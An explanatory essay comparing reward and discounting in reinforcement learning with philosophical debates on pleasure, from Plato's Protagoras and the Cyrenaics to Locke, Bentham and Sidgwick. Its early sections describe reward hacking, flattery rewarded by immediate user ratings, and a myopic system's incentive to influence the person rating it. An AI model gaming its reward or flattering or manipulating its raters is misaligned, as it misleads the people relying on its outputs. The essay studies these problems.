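# Can Immediate Reward Guide Good Action, or Must Reflection Correct It?

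## The question and the terms it needs

An immediate reward is a good or bad signal that directly follows an act. For a person it may be a pleasant taste or praise, and for a computer program it is a number. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether pleasure can guide a life and how far thought has to overrule it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error from a numerical score, face a similar problem when they decide what the score should measure and how far ahead it should count. In both fields, the question is when an agent will act well by pursuing immediate reward and when something must correct that reward first.

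Reflective correction includes correction based on a forecast, on what happened, or on reasoning. It can fail too, since forecasts can be wrong and an outcome can look better than it is.

### Agents, rewards and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. An agent is whatever makes the decisions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, a short introduction to the field, divides this interaction into time steps. At each step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and faces a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability that it will pick each available action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to get more reward.

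The state is somewhat idealised. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer overview with the same main title, starts with an agent that receives only observations and keeps its own internal record of them. It then assumes, for simplicity, that an observation reveals the true state of the environment. In practice, an agent often has only an instrument reading to work from.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as a first example. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat first switches the heater at random, and over many trials it settles on turning the heater on when the room is cold.

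Suppose, though, that the room stands at 60°F and warms by one degree per step. Neither action will earn anything at the next step. A thermostat that counted only the next reward would have no reason to turn the heater on. This is why the agent's usual aim is the return, the sum of the next reward and the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it comes after the next reward, r₁. A reward ten steps after r₁ keeps about 35% of its value when γ = 0.9 and about 0.1% when γ = 0.5. When γ = 0, only r₁ counts, and training this way is called myopic optimisation. The horizon is the number of steps ahead at which rewards still count, so γ = 0 gives a horizon of one.

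Barto justifies the discount factor, γ, as the mathematically simplest way to handle an agent that may go on acting forever, not as a judgment about how much the future matters. When every trial has a natural end, γ can be 1.

A value function gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect from there, given how it will act. The room at 60°F with the heater running has a reward of 0 and a high value. The agent receives rewards directly but has to estimate values from experience. This is hard partly because of credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many earlier decisions led to a late reward. An immediate reward mostly avoids this problem because it comes right after the action that produced it. This is a practical advantage of short horizons, apart from safety.

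### Rewards that come from people

A designer can write the thermostat's reward in one line, but nobody can do that for "a helpful answer". Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed learning the reward instead in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A reward model is trained on human judgements to predict how good a piece of behaviour is, and its prediction serves as the agent's reward. This separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

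The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, people can judge an outcome more easily than they could produce the right behaviour. This assumption depends on what "outcome" means. Someone who rates financial advice as soon as they finish reading it has judged the advice but not its outcome, which is still months away.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies the idea to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Lambert describes three steps. Developers train a model to answer users' questions, collect people's preferences to train a reward model, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the language model moves further from its starting version.

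In the standard form of RLHF, the model gets one prompt, writes one reply and receives one reward, and then the episode ends. The reply has no influence on the next prompt. Developers usually set the discount factor γ to 1, its most far-sighted value, but this only spreads the reward evenly over the pieces of text within the reply and gives no weight to anything that happens afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) therefore lists RLHF for language models among the myopic objectives, though Lambert points out that longer conversations can have a longer horizon. So what counts as "immediate" depends on where a step ends, and a step may be one movement of a robot arm or a thousand words of text.

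### One now or three later

Most of the difficulty appears in a small example where an agent chooses between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterward, while action B gives 0 now and 3 at the next step.

The return from A is 1, and the return from B is 0 + 3γ. An agent with γ = 0 compares 1 with 0 and takes A. An agent takes B if 3γ is greater than 1, which means γ is above 1/3. If the rewards measure what the designer cares about, the short-sighted agent gets 2 less than it could have.

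One fix is to raise γ. Another is to change the reward and leave the agent as it is. Suppose an overseer, a person or program that supplies part of the reward, expects B to turn out well and adds 2 to B's immediate reward. The agent with γ = 0 now compares 1 with 2 and takes B. It still gives no weight to the next step, because the overseer has looked ahead on its behalf. Any bonus above 1 would work, but an agent with γ = 2/3 would value the later 3 at 2, so a bonus of 2 in effect adds the discounted value of the next state to the reward.

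In a second version of the case, the meter wrongly reads 3 for B, but B's true worth, everything included, is −1. The reading for A is still correct.

The agent with γ = 0 takes A and does 1 unit of good, but only because it gives the meter reading no weight. The agent with γ above 1/3 takes B, as before, and does 1 unit of harm. It plans as well as it did before and finds the action with the highest return, but the return is wrong.

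An overseer who trusts the meter will go on adding 2 to B, and then the short-sighted agent takes B too. An overseer who knows the truth might instead subtract 1 from B. The agent with γ = 0 then avoids B, because −1 is less than 1. A far-sighted agent may still take it, because B now returns −1 + 3γ, which is above 1 whenever γ is above 2/3. The table shows these cases, with γ = 0.9 for the far-sighted agent and the true worth of each choice in brackets.

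| Situation | Agent with γ = 0 | Agent with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The later 3 is accurate | A (1) | B (3) |
| The later 3 is accurate; overseer adds 2 to B | B (3) | B (3) |
| The later 3 is false | A (1) | B (−1) |
| The later 3 is false; overseer trusts it and adds 2 to B | B (−1) | B (−1) |
| The later 3 is false; overseer knows and takes 1 off B | A (1) | B (−1) |

### Two different faults

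A reward can be wrong in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both lead to a bad choice. It can come before the consequences, which makes it accurate but incomplete, like the 0 for action B when the later 3 is accurate. Or it can measure the wrong thing, like the 3 on the broken meter. A gap between what a reward measures and what its designer wants is usually called reward misspecification.

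A reward can be misspecified even when it arrives immediately, so a short horizon protects an agent only from false rewards that lie beyond it. Leike and colleagues give the example of BLEU, a standard score for machine translation. They call it a poor proxy for real performance, and it produces degenerate results when a system optimises it directly. If the false 3 in the example arrived at once, the agent with γ = 0 would take B as readily as any other agent. Flattery from a chatbot can work the same way, since the user gives a good rating right after the pleasing reply.

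The remedies also conflict with each other. A longer horizon corrects for a reward that comes too early, because it counts the later consequences. But it also counts every later measurement error, and a capable agent will look for the path with the highest measured total. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) write in *MONA* that where the reward differs from the designer's intention, the policies with the highest return tend not to do quite what the designer wanted, and that this problem gets worse as learning improves. The extreme case is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through behaviour that its designer would reject if they understood it.

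None of this makes long horizons bad. In Go, the reward for winning matches the goal exactly. In the second game of a match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move, the 37th, that top players at first took for a blunder but understood after the game to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues draw a warning from this example: when the reward may be misspecified, a baffling move could be a discovery or an exploit of a flawed reward, and people cannot in general count on telling which.

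So whether an agent should look further ahead depends on how good the later signals are. Likewise, an overseer's correction helps only to the extent that it rests on better evidence than the reading it corrects. The overseer who trusted the meter was reflecting, in the relevant sense, but made the short-sighted agent's choice worse.

### Where foresight can sit

Designers have options besides an agent that ignores the future and one that chases every later reward. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish between foresight from optimisation and foresight from an overseer's approval. They note that a policy may operate over long periods whatever its training rewarded, so foresight can also lie in the policy itself.

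It can be part of the training objective, as in the ordinary case where γ is above 0 and the horizon is longer than one step. Training then credits an action with the rewards that actually followed it, so the agent can learn strategies that nobody foresaw, both good and harmful. In the example, this is the agent that works out 3γ for itself.

Training that looks at only one step can still account for later consequences, because the reward for that step already includes somebody's estimate of what the action will lead to. Farquhar and colleagues write this reward as the sum of an instantaneous part and a non-myopic approval part, which for action B in the example are 0 and 2. In the approval part, the overseer scores the action's future usefulness immediately, without seeing the result. An agent trained this way has no incentive to learn a long plan whose steps do not look good to the overseer.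 It therefore gives up surprising good plans as well as surprising bad ones, and it inherits the overseer's mistakes.

An agent can also use foresight in its own reasoning when it acts, by using a model of its surroundings to compare possible futures before it chooses. Barto describes an agent with an accurate model of each action's immediate effects and a correct value function. This agent acts optimally by looking only one step ahead, because the values already account for everything later. Language models are a less clear case. Farquhar and colleagues point out that models trained only to predict the next piece of text still produce coherent paragraphs. Similarly, a model that has learned from single replies can draw up a plan for a month.

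Short-sighted training therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. It removes one reason for the agent to learn long plans, but the agent may have learned to make them elsewhere. *MONA* acknowledges that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", the model may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning did not directly encourage. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adds that a myopic system can still have an incentive to influence the person whose reward it seeks. Reasoning at the moment of action could equally help, because the agent might notice that the meter is broken, but whether it then takes A depends on its goals.

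### Pleasure and reward

Pleasure is the oldest candidate for an immediate signal that could guide action, and its likeness to reward is more than verbal. The term "reinforcement" comes from experiments on animal learning, and Barto traces the simplest learning methods to a commonsense idea that the psychologist Edward Thorndike named the Law of Effect: if a satisfactory state of affairs follows an action, the tendency to produce that action grows stronger. Pleasure and reward both arrive soon after an action and evaluate it without showing what would have been best. Both also leave room for a slower assessment, roughly like that of a value function, since a person can enjoy an evening and still judge that it has left them worse placed for the morning.

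Reward and pleasure differ in several ways. A reward is a number, and nobody has to feel it. The thermostat receives rewards without feeling pleasure, and Barto writes elsewhere that evaluative feedback "need not involve pleasure or pain". A reward is also chosen by a designer, and it is right or wrong according to what that designer wanted. Pleasure has no designer in that sense, so anyone who calls a pleasure misleading needs another standard, such as the person's health, their later pleasures or their considered view of how to live. People disagree about which of these standards is right.

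Some philosophers go further and hold that pleasure is itself the good. On that view, a pleasure can still come too early and bring pain after it, as in the example of one now or three later. It is much less clear that a pleasure could be a false reading of the good, because there is no separate good for it to be a reading of.

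## Ancient arguments about pleasure as a guide to action

In Plato's *Protagoras* (1924, in W.R.M. Lamb's translation), Socrates argues that even if pleasure is the good, people can go wrong by following it. They misjudge how much pleasure an action will bring, consistently overrating whatever is near. He is talking with Protagoras, a famous sophist, or paid travelling teacher. The argument runs from 351 to 357 in the standard page numbering of Plato's works.

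### Socrates' argument from measurement

At 351b–e, Socrates asks whether things are good insofar as they are pleasant, leaving aside any other results. Protagoras thinks it safer to say that some pleasant things are not good and some painful things are not bad, but he agrees to look into the question.

Socrates then brings up the common opinion that someone can know what is best, be free to do it, and still do something else because pleasure has "overcome" them. On this view, knowledge is like a slave that any passion can drag about. Socrates and Protagoras both reject the view, so they need another explanation of what happens to such a person.

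Socrates starts by asking why people call some pleasures bad, such as those of food, drink and sex (353c–354e). He supposes most people would answer that these pleasures later lead to disease and poverty, which are painful. Exercise, military service and surgery hurt, but people call them good because they lead to health, safety and wealth. Socrates challenges these people to name any reason other than pleasure or pain for calling something good or bad, and Protagoras agrees that they could not. So for them the good is pleasure and the bad is pain, counted over everything that follows from an act.

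In *Protagoras* 355a–e, Socrates substitutes "good" for "pleasant". If the two words name one thing, a person "overcome by pleasure" does what is bad, knowing it to be bad, because they are overcome by the good. He imagines a rude questioner laughing at this explanation. It can only mean that the person took a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good, and someone who cares only about pleasure and pain has no motive to make a trade they know to be bad.

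At 356a–c, Socrates considers the objection that immediate pleasure differs in kind from later pleasure, and replies that the two differ only in pleasure and pain. He says a practised weigher puts near and distant feelings in the same scales and chooses the course with more pleasure. In terms of the return, this amounts to a discount factor of 1, so a later pleasure keeps its full weight.

Socrates explains the bad trade by comparing it to errors of sight. An object looks larger when it is near than when it is far away. If our lives depended on choosing large objects, appearances would often mislead us and an art of measurement would save us. He thinks pleasures and pains also seem larger when they are near. Suppose an evening's drinking brings 5 units of pleasure and the illness afterwards brings 8 units of pain, but from a distance the pain seems like only 3. The drinker expects a net gain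 of 2 but ends up with a net loss of 3. John Locke later used the same comparison, and experimenters have since measured how quickly delayed rewards lose their value for animals and people.

Plato has Socrates conclude at 357e that being overcome by pleasure is "ignorance in the highest degree".

This conclusion depends on people always doing what they judge to be best. Socrates says at 358b–d that this is human nature, and the sophists present agree, but it is close to what most people deny. Someone might measure correctly and still find the drink in front of them hard to refuse. Socrates also puts off explaining what the art of measurement is. He offers no unit of pleasure or method for comparing a headache with a song, so he has shown at most that a hedonist (someone who holds that pleasure is the good) would need such an art.

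Whether measurement could correct our judgements of pleasure depends partly on what distorts them. In *Planning for Pleasure*, a thesis on Plato, O'Reilly (2019) attributes the distortion to the effect of time, disagreeing with the scholar Jessica Moss, who attributes it to the nature of pleasure. Correcting for distance in time is enough if O'Reilly is right, but if Moss is right, a person could also misjudge two equally distant pleasures and would need another remedy.

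### Does Socrates believe the premise?

Wilburn (2016) points out in *Plato's Protagoras the Hedonist* that the *Protagoras* is the only dialogue by Plato in which Socrates relies on hedonism. *Plato on Pleasure and Pain* lists passages in the *Gorgias*, *Republic* and *Philebus* where Plato argues that pleasure is not the good. It is therefore odd that Socrates uses hedonism in the *Protagoras* to defend a view that matters to him, that knowledge is powerful.

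Some scholars think Socrates sincerely accepts hedonism in Plato's *Protagoras*. Wilburn quotes one of them, E.R. Dodds, who found "no hint" in the dialogue that Socrates assumes it merely for the sake of argument. Others, including Wilburn, think Socrates borrows the premise from his opponents to show them what follows from it. Wilburn attributes the hedonism both to ordinary people and to Protagoras. He argues that a sophist has to please crowds, and that Protagoras, in his speech on goodness at 334a–c, talks only about what is good for bodies, such as food, drugs and olive oil. Wilburn admits that his case rests on insinuation and that nothing in the dialogue logically commits Protagoras to hedonism.

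Whether Socrates himself accepted hedonism matters more for Plato's biography than for the question of whether pleasure can guide action. Even if he only borrows the premise, he still argues for what anyone who accepts it should do. O'Keefe (2002), in *The Cyrenaics on Pleasure, Happiness, and Future-Concern*, sets the dispute aside for this reason. Later hedonists could adopt the position whether or not Socrates held it, and one school of them rejected it.

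### The Cyrenaic reply

Aristippus of Cyrene followed Socrates, and his grandson, also called Aristippus, developed much of the Cyrenaic school's theory. The Cyrenaics held that pleasure is the good but saw no need to add it up over a life. Diogenes Laertius, a much later biographer of philosophers, reports at II.87–88 that their end, the thing worth choosing for itself, was the particular pleasure. They considered happiness only a collection of such pleasures and valued it because of them. According to Athenaeus, at XII 544a, Aristippus considered past and future enjoyment "nothing to him", because the past is gone and the future is unclear and not yet here.

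On this view, the present cannot be a single instant. As O'Keefe notes, even someone reaching for a glass of water is looking a few seconds ahead. But the Cyrenaics refused to give up a pleasure at hand for a larger one later.

Hedonism alone does not explain this refusal. If episodes of pleasure matter most, it seems natural to want as many as possible, and Socrates' measuring seems to be the way to get them. O'Keefe imagines a man who spends all his money on a wild trip to Las Vegas and ends up poor, hungry and ill. It is hard to see why a hedonist would recommend that.

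Terence Irwin answers that the Cyrenaics doubted whether a person lasts through time. If the man who wakes up ill is someone else, the traveller has no reason to save money for him. This would explain a lot, but Irwin admits that he has no direct evidence for it. He relies partly on Plutarch's report that the Cyrenaics would say "I am sweetened" but not "I am walled". Irwin takes this to mean they doubted that we can grasp anything made of parts, including a self made of stages. O'Keefe replies that "walled" was a critic's joke, and that the Cyrenaics spoke of happiness as a real sum of pleasures over a life, which seems to require a person who lasts through that life. Ancient writers also enjoyed reporting shocking Cyrenaic opinions, and they would hardly have left this one out.

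Another possibility is that the Cyrenaics thought planning for pleasure is self-defeating. On this reading, they cared about future pleasure but believed that people who toil for it end up with less than people who enjoy what is at hand. They would then share Socrates' aim and disagree only about the method, and experience could in principle show who was right. The evidence for this reading is Aristippus' remark that the future is unclear and a report at II.89–90 that the Cyrenaics found it "most disagreeable" to accumulate the pleasures that produce happiness. O'Keefe finds it implausible that planning is self-defeating, since people can often predict the effects of their actions well enough to make waiting worthwhile.

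O'Keefe leans towards the explanation that what is good for a person depends on what that person wants now, which breaks with Socrates more sharply. Clement of Alexandria reports that the Annicereans, a later branch of the Cyrenaic school, recognised no end for life as a whole and gave each action its own end, the pleasure that results from it. O'Keefe illustrates this with his father, who smoked and worried less about the cancer he might get in ten years than about the corns on his feet. Socrates would say that the father misjudges the sizes of the two pains, because the cancer would hurt far more. The Cyrenaic can agree that it would hurt more, but reply that the father may know this and still care more about the smaller pain. He has made no mistake if his present desires determine what is good for him.

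Measuring pleasures cannot settle this dispute, which is about whether a person should care equally about all the times of their life. The Cyrenaic defence, however, excuses only people who do not care about their future. By the same reasoning, someone who wants now to be healthy at seventy has a good reason to plan. Even people who do not care about their future have some use for prudence, since a man who leaps without looking may break his leg a second later, and he already wants to avoid that.

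None of these explanations is secure, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cyrenaics* calls them "plausible speculations". No Cyrenaic work survives, and O'Keefe (2021), in a later survey also called *Cyrenaics*, describes the longest ancient report, by Diogenes Laertius, as gossipy. One manuscript of Diogenes II.90 has an extra "not", so that the passage describes as disagreeable the accumulation of pleasures that does *not* produce happiness. This would support the reading on which planning defeats itself.

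There is also evidence that the Cyrenaics were less reckless than their slogans suggest. They advised people to anticipate future evils so that these would hurt less, and Aristippus recommended getting an education. O'Keefe mentions in a survey the suggestion that "live in the moment" was only their rule of thumb. In *The Pleasure of Presence*, Roochnik (2024) proposes that Aristippus enjoyed being absorbed in the present, whatever it contained, much as a carpenter might lose track of time at work. Roochnik acknowledges that this is speculation. He draws on the anecdotes about Aristippus at the court of the tyrant Dionysius, which are weak evidence if, as O'Keefe thinks, the more shocking ones are mostly slander.

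### Epicurus on choice and avoidance

Epicurus was a hedonist too, but he agreed with Socrates about planning. In his *Letter to Menoeceus* (Diogenes Laertius X.129), he writes that we judge every good thing by feeling. He considers every pleasure good but not always worth choosing, and adds that we often pass over pleasures when greater trouble follows from them and put up with long pains that bring a greater pleasure.

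These two claims are consistent because pleasure can be the measure of what is good even if choosing well requires reasoning. A drinker can feel how pleasant wine is by tasting it, and for Epicurus no higher standard could overrule that feeling. But anyone who chooses the wine also chooses the next morning, so they have to estimate how it will feel and compare that with the pleasure of drinking. Epicurus calls the ability to do this prudence, and at X.132 he ranks it above the other virtues. A prudent person refuses the wine because they expect it to bring more pain than pleasure, without appealing to any separate value. Whether such a forecast is right depends on how the drinker feels the next morning.

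Epicurus and the Cyrenaics started from the same good but reached very different conclusions, and O'Keefe thinks much of the difference comes from their beliefs about memory and expectation. Epicurus held that looking forward to a pleasure is itself pleasant. The Cyrenaics denied this because, they said, time wears out the soul's movement. On Epicurus's view, then, a person who plans gets some of the benefit at once, while on the Cyrenaic view planning brings nothing until the pleasure arrives, and the planner has given something up in the meantime. Epicurus was also less troubled by uncertainty. He writes at X.127 that the future is neither wholly ours nor wholly not ours, so we should neither count on it nor despair of it.

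Reasoning can also change the feelings themselves. At X.125, Epicurus calls it foolish to fear death because the thought of it is painful, when death itself will not hurt. The fear is real and unpleasant, but it rests on a false belief and should disappear when the belief does. This partly explains how a feeling could mislead someone who takes feeling as the standard, since the pain of the fear is poor evidence about what is coming.

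Martínez and Labiano (2022), in *Epicurus and the paradox of hedonism*, describe how Epicurus classified desires: those for food and shelter are natural and necessary, a desire for luxurious food is natural but unnecessary, and desires for wealth, power or fame come from false beliefs and have no limit. Only the necessary desires are easy to satisfy and hard to get rid of, so Epicurus mostly recommends giving desires up. Someone who is content with bread and water then has fewer difficult trade-offs to make.

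Weighing pleasure against pain also depends on a disputed idea of pleasure. Epicurus defines pleasure at X.131 as the absence of pain in the body and of trouble in the soul. The Cyrenaics answered that this is the condition of a corpse. Martínez and Labiano, who otherwise favour Epicurus, reject his view that there is no middle state between pleasure and pain, citing research that finds different brain regions at work in each. If pleasure and pain are separate kinds of experience, a person cannot simply subtract one from the other and needs a rule for how much pleasure makes up for a given amount of pain. The difference in brain regions alone does not prove that there is no such rule, but neither Socrates nor Epicurus provides one.

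People who single-mindedly chase pleasure tend not to get it, a problem known as the "paradox of hedonism." Martínez and Labiano also argue that Epicurus's modest desires let him escape this paradox, while the Cyrenaics have no reply to it. That seems too quick, because if the Cyrenaics believed that toiling for future pleasure defeats itself, they had already noticed part of the problem.

### A life of pleasure without thought

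Epicurus treats memory and calculation as aids to a pleasant life. In Plato's *Philebus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1925), Socrates tests whether pleasure would be worth anything without them (20b–21d). He asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, whether he would like to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would, and that he would need nothing else.

Socrates then asks Protarchus to imagine having pleasure but no mind. Without knowledge or true opinion, Protarchus would not know whether he was enjoying himself. Without memory, he would not remember any pleasure, and without calculation he could not predict future pleasures. He would be living the life of "a mollusc or some other shell-fish". This leaves Protarchus speechless. Socrates then describes a life of thought without pleasure or pain, and Protarchus does not want that either. He says everyone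 would choose a life with both pleasure and thought. They had agreed that the good must be sufficient by itself, so neither pleasure nor thought alone can be the good.

In *The Jellyfish's Pleasures*, O'Reilly says the animal in Socrates' argument is probably a jellyfish. This matters because Aristotle thought jellyfish were barely distinct from plants and doubted that they have sensation. O'Reilly reads the passage as a reductio, an argument that assumes a claim to show that it fails. Socrates grants Protarchus the greatest pleasures, then takes away one mental ability after another until nobody is left to enjoy those pleasures. The creature's body may undergo the changes that normally please an animal, but the creature feels no enjoyment.

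The Greek allows a weaker reading. In the standard translation of 21c, Protarchus would not realise that he was enjoying himself "even while you do", which implies that he would still be enjoying himself. O'Reilly prefers "even if you were enjoying", but concedes that Greek would normally mark such a condition with a particle that the text lacks.

Surprisingly, O'Reilly's stronger reading may do less damage to hedonism than the weaker one. If pleasure requires thought, a hedonist can say that the jellyfish has a bad life because it has no real pleasure, and keep pleasure as the measure. On the weaker reading, the jellyfish has as much pleasure as possible and we still would not change places with it, so we must value something else as well. On either reading, pleasure could not guide the jellyfish, because the jellyfish can neither recall what pleased it nor foresee what will, and so could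 not do the measuring that Socrates recommends in the *Protagoras*.

### Aristotle and the trained taste

Measuring pleasures, as Socrates and Epicurus describe it, assumes that how a pleasure feels at the time is a good guide to its worth. Aristotle denies this in Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Things that taste sweet to a healthy person do not taste sweet to someone with a fever, and he thinks character can distort enjoyment similarly. The feverish person misjudges food they are already tasting, so correcting for distance in time would not help them.

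Aristotle also rejects the idea that pleasures differ only in amount. In X.5, he argues that each activity has its own pleasure, which strengthens it, while pleasures from other activities interfere with it. People who enjoy geometry become better at it, but a lover of the flute cannot follow a discussion while someone is playing. He judges a pleasure good or bad by whether its activity is worthy. A bad pleasure therefore does not become good by being large enough, though it could on Socrates' scales.

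Aristotle argues at 1176a15–22 that the good person is the measure of what is pleasant. What such a person enjoys is truly pleasant, and what pleases only the corrupt is pleasant only to people in that condition. On this view, immediate pleasure can be a reliable guide, but only for someone who has already learned to enjoy the right things. Children therefore need training before they can trust what they feel. Aristotle says at X.1 that we steer the young by pleasure and pain, and that enjoying and hating the right things has the greatest bearing on virtue of character.

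This reasoning risks being circular. If good people are those who enjoy good things, and good things are whatever good people enjoy, nobody can tell who the good people are. Aristotle partly avoids the circle by ranking activities as worthy or unworthy before he ranks their pleasures. But his judgment of pleasures then depends largely on his ranking of activities, and a hedonist will ask what justifies that ranking.

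The Cyrenaics used almost the same example as Aristotle but drew the opposite lesson. Honey tastes sweet to most people and bitter to some who are ill, and from cases like this they concluded that nobody can know what the honey itself is like, since each person has only their own experience. Aristotle treats the healthy person's taste as correct. This is easy to defend in the case of a fever, because a doctor can check for other signs of illness. But a corrupt character may have no such sign that everyone accepts, and people with a bad upbringing will be as sure of their own taste as anyone else.

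## Modern arguments about correcting desire by reflection

Socrates held that people always do what they judge to be best. John Locke assumed much the same in the first edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), but changed his mind in the second (1694), where he writes that someone can see the greater good, admit that it is greater, and still not pursue it. Locke then had to explain what moves people to act and how thinking could change it.

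### Locke on suspending desire

Locke argues in book II, chapter 21 of the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that uneasiness moves the will. By uneasiness he means any discomfort of body or mind, including the discomfort of wanting something one lacks. He describes a drunkard who sees that he is losing his health and money and resolves, between drinking bouts, to stop. At the usual hour he misses his companions and his wine, and he goes to the tavern. He still knows what the greater good is, but it is only an idea in his mind, so the craving he feels at that moment determines what he does.

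Locke writes at II.xxi.60 that a pleasure or pain is exactly as great as it feels, so nobody would choose wrongly if actions had no consequences. People go wrong when they compare present pleasures and pains with future ones. Like Socrates, he thinks near pleasures look too large, and he supposes that nobody would touch wine if the headache arrived the moment they put down the glass. People also persuade themselves that a bad consequence may not happen, or they act hastily and overlook things they know.

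Locke's remedy is to suspend a desire, putting off acting on it while examining where it leads, which he thinks the mind can usually do. Examination works partly by producing new feelings. Someone who thinks about a distant good for long enough begins to want it, and the uneasiness of wanting it can compete with the original desire. Locke also thinks practice can change tastes, so that people can learn to like bread or tobacco for their health.

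But if uneasiness determines every act of will, and suspending a desire is an act of will, then some uneasiness must prompt the suspension. Walsh, in *Locke and the Power to Suspend Desire*, reports that Philippus van Limborch, one of Locke's correspondents, thought Locke had admitted an event that no earlier cause determines, and pressed him about it. *Locke on the Suspension of Desire* (1998) explains that Locke held in the first edition that acts of willing cannot be voluntary, and the new power fits awkwardly with that view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* acknowledges that the addition seems to threaten incoherence but argues that Locke avoids it.

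Locke could reply from II.xxi.52–53, where he writes that the same necessity that makes people pursue happiness also makes them stop and check whether a particular desire will lead to it. The pause would then have a cause, namely a standing concern for happiness. But this concern has to be strong enough at the right moment, and the drunkard's concern for his future is weakest when he most needs it. Locke excuses people on the rack or overcome by a violent passion, who cannot stop to think, but he blames everyone else for not stopping. He gives no way to tell which group the drunkard belongs to. This matters if Leisinger is right that Locke considers the power to suspend and examine desire necessary for liberty, because a drunkard without that power would not be free even if nobody forced him into the tavern.

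### Bentham's calculation

Someone who has paused still needs a way to examine the choice. Jeremy Bentham set one out in chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He founded modern utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. He values a pleasure or pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and "propinquity", or nearness in time. To judge an act, he also considers fecundity (the chance that a feeling will lead to more of the same kind) and purity (the chance that it will not lead to the opposite kind). Finally, he considers extent, the number of people affected.

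Bentham gives no numbers, but invented ones make his procedure easy to follow. Suppose someone is deciding whether to go to a noisy party and measures intensity in units per hour.

| Feeling | Intensity × hours | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment at the party | 4 × 3 | 1 | +12 |
| Discomfort from the noise | 1 × 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Lunch next day with a new friend | 5 × 2 | 0.5 | +5 |
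| Tiredness at work next day | 2 × 8 | 0.75 | −12 |
| A neighbour's lost sleep | 1 × 3 | 1 | −3 |

The first four rows add up to +2, so the party is good for the guest. With the neighbour included, the total is −1, so it is slightly bad overall.

The calculation treats certainty as a probability, so a lunch worth 10 with a one-in-two chance of happening counts as 5. The table leaves out nearness. If the guest multiplies the next day's feelings by 0.8 because they are a day away, the lunch counts as +4 and the tiredness as −9.6, and the overall total becomes +0.4. This discount changes the party from slightly bad to slightly good, although everyone will feel the same as before.

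Bentham argues that people already count nearness, since an estate in land is worth more the sooner its owner takes possession. This is true of prices, but an heir who has to wait thirty years may die first. To the extent that the lower price reflects this uncertainty, a separate discount for nearness would count it twice, because the calculation already includes it.

Bentham did not expect anyone to go through these steps before every decision, but he wanted people to keep the procedure in view and come as close to it as they could. Even an approximation requires some way of estimating intensity. In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick (1907), himself a utilitarian, had doubts about such estimates. He found comparisons of pleasures vague even when both lay in a person's own past, and noticed that they vary with the person's present state, so a tired guest and a rested one would fill in the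 table differently.

### Equal concern for all times, and judges who know both pleasures

Sidgwick was much more confident about time. His principle is that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now", which amounts to a discount factor of 1. A person may still prefer a present good because it is more certain, or care more about a week ten years from now if they will be better able to enjoy it then. Sidgwick rules out only a preference based on date alone, and adds that the principle holds whether or not the good is pleasure.

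Sidgwick offers no proof of the principle of equal concern across time, because he thinks it is as self-evident as an axiom of mathematics. A Cyrenaic, for whom a person's good depends on what they want now, would disagree. Sidgwick also derives a second principle by similar reasoning, that one person's good matters no more than another's. So if an egoist may ask why they should give up their own pleasure for someone else's, they can equally ask why they should give up a present pleasure for a future one. Sidgwick raises this question later in the book, and people who accept equal concern across time but reject it across persons cannot easily answer it.

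John Stuart Mill questioned a different part of Bentham's calculation. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argues that some pleasures are better in kind and proposes a test for identifying them. If nearly everyone who has experienced two pleasures prefers one, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, that pleasure is of higher quality. Mill uses the test to rank intellectual pleasures above bodily ones. It relies on the judgment of people with wider experience to correct an untrained person's preference.

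Many people who know both kinds of pleasure choose the lower one. Mill replies, in a passage that Sidgwick quotes, that "infirmity of character" leads people to choose a nearer good that they know to be less valuable. This is plausible for someone who ruins their health and regrets it. But if Mill attributes every choice of the lower pleasure to weakness, no choice could count against his ranking. Mill's test also assumes that a judge can still appreciate both pleasures fully. A scholar who finds card games dull may have lost the ability to enjoy them as other players do, and in that case the scholar's preference is weak evidence of how good the games are for those players.

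### Reasons not to reflect all the time

All these methods require people to examine their own feelings, and doing this constantly may reduce their pleasure. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and moralist, supplied the basis for this objection in his eleventh sermon. He distinguishes self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular appetites and affections that aim at outside things, as hunger aims at food and ambition at honour. In his view, happiness consists in these appetites getting what they aim at, so a person who wanted only to be happy would have no source of happiness.

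Sidgwick thinks Butler overstates the point, since a pleasant smell can please someone who wanted nothing beforehand, but he agrees that many desires have objects other than pleasure. He also denies that hunger is normally a desire to escape pain, which counts against Locke's view of desire as uneasiness. Hunger hurts only when a person is ill or has waited too long to eat. Someone who merely wanted to be rid of a painful desire could also suppress it instead of satisfying it.

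Sidgwick illustrates the paradox of hedonism with games. Before a game begins, an ordinary player does not care about winning and wants only the excitement of the contest. But to get the full excitement, the player has to start caring about winning. Someone who keeps checking whether they are having fun never becomes eager enough. The same applies to study and to making art, but hardly to food, which a glutton can enjoy while thinking only of the pleasure of eating.

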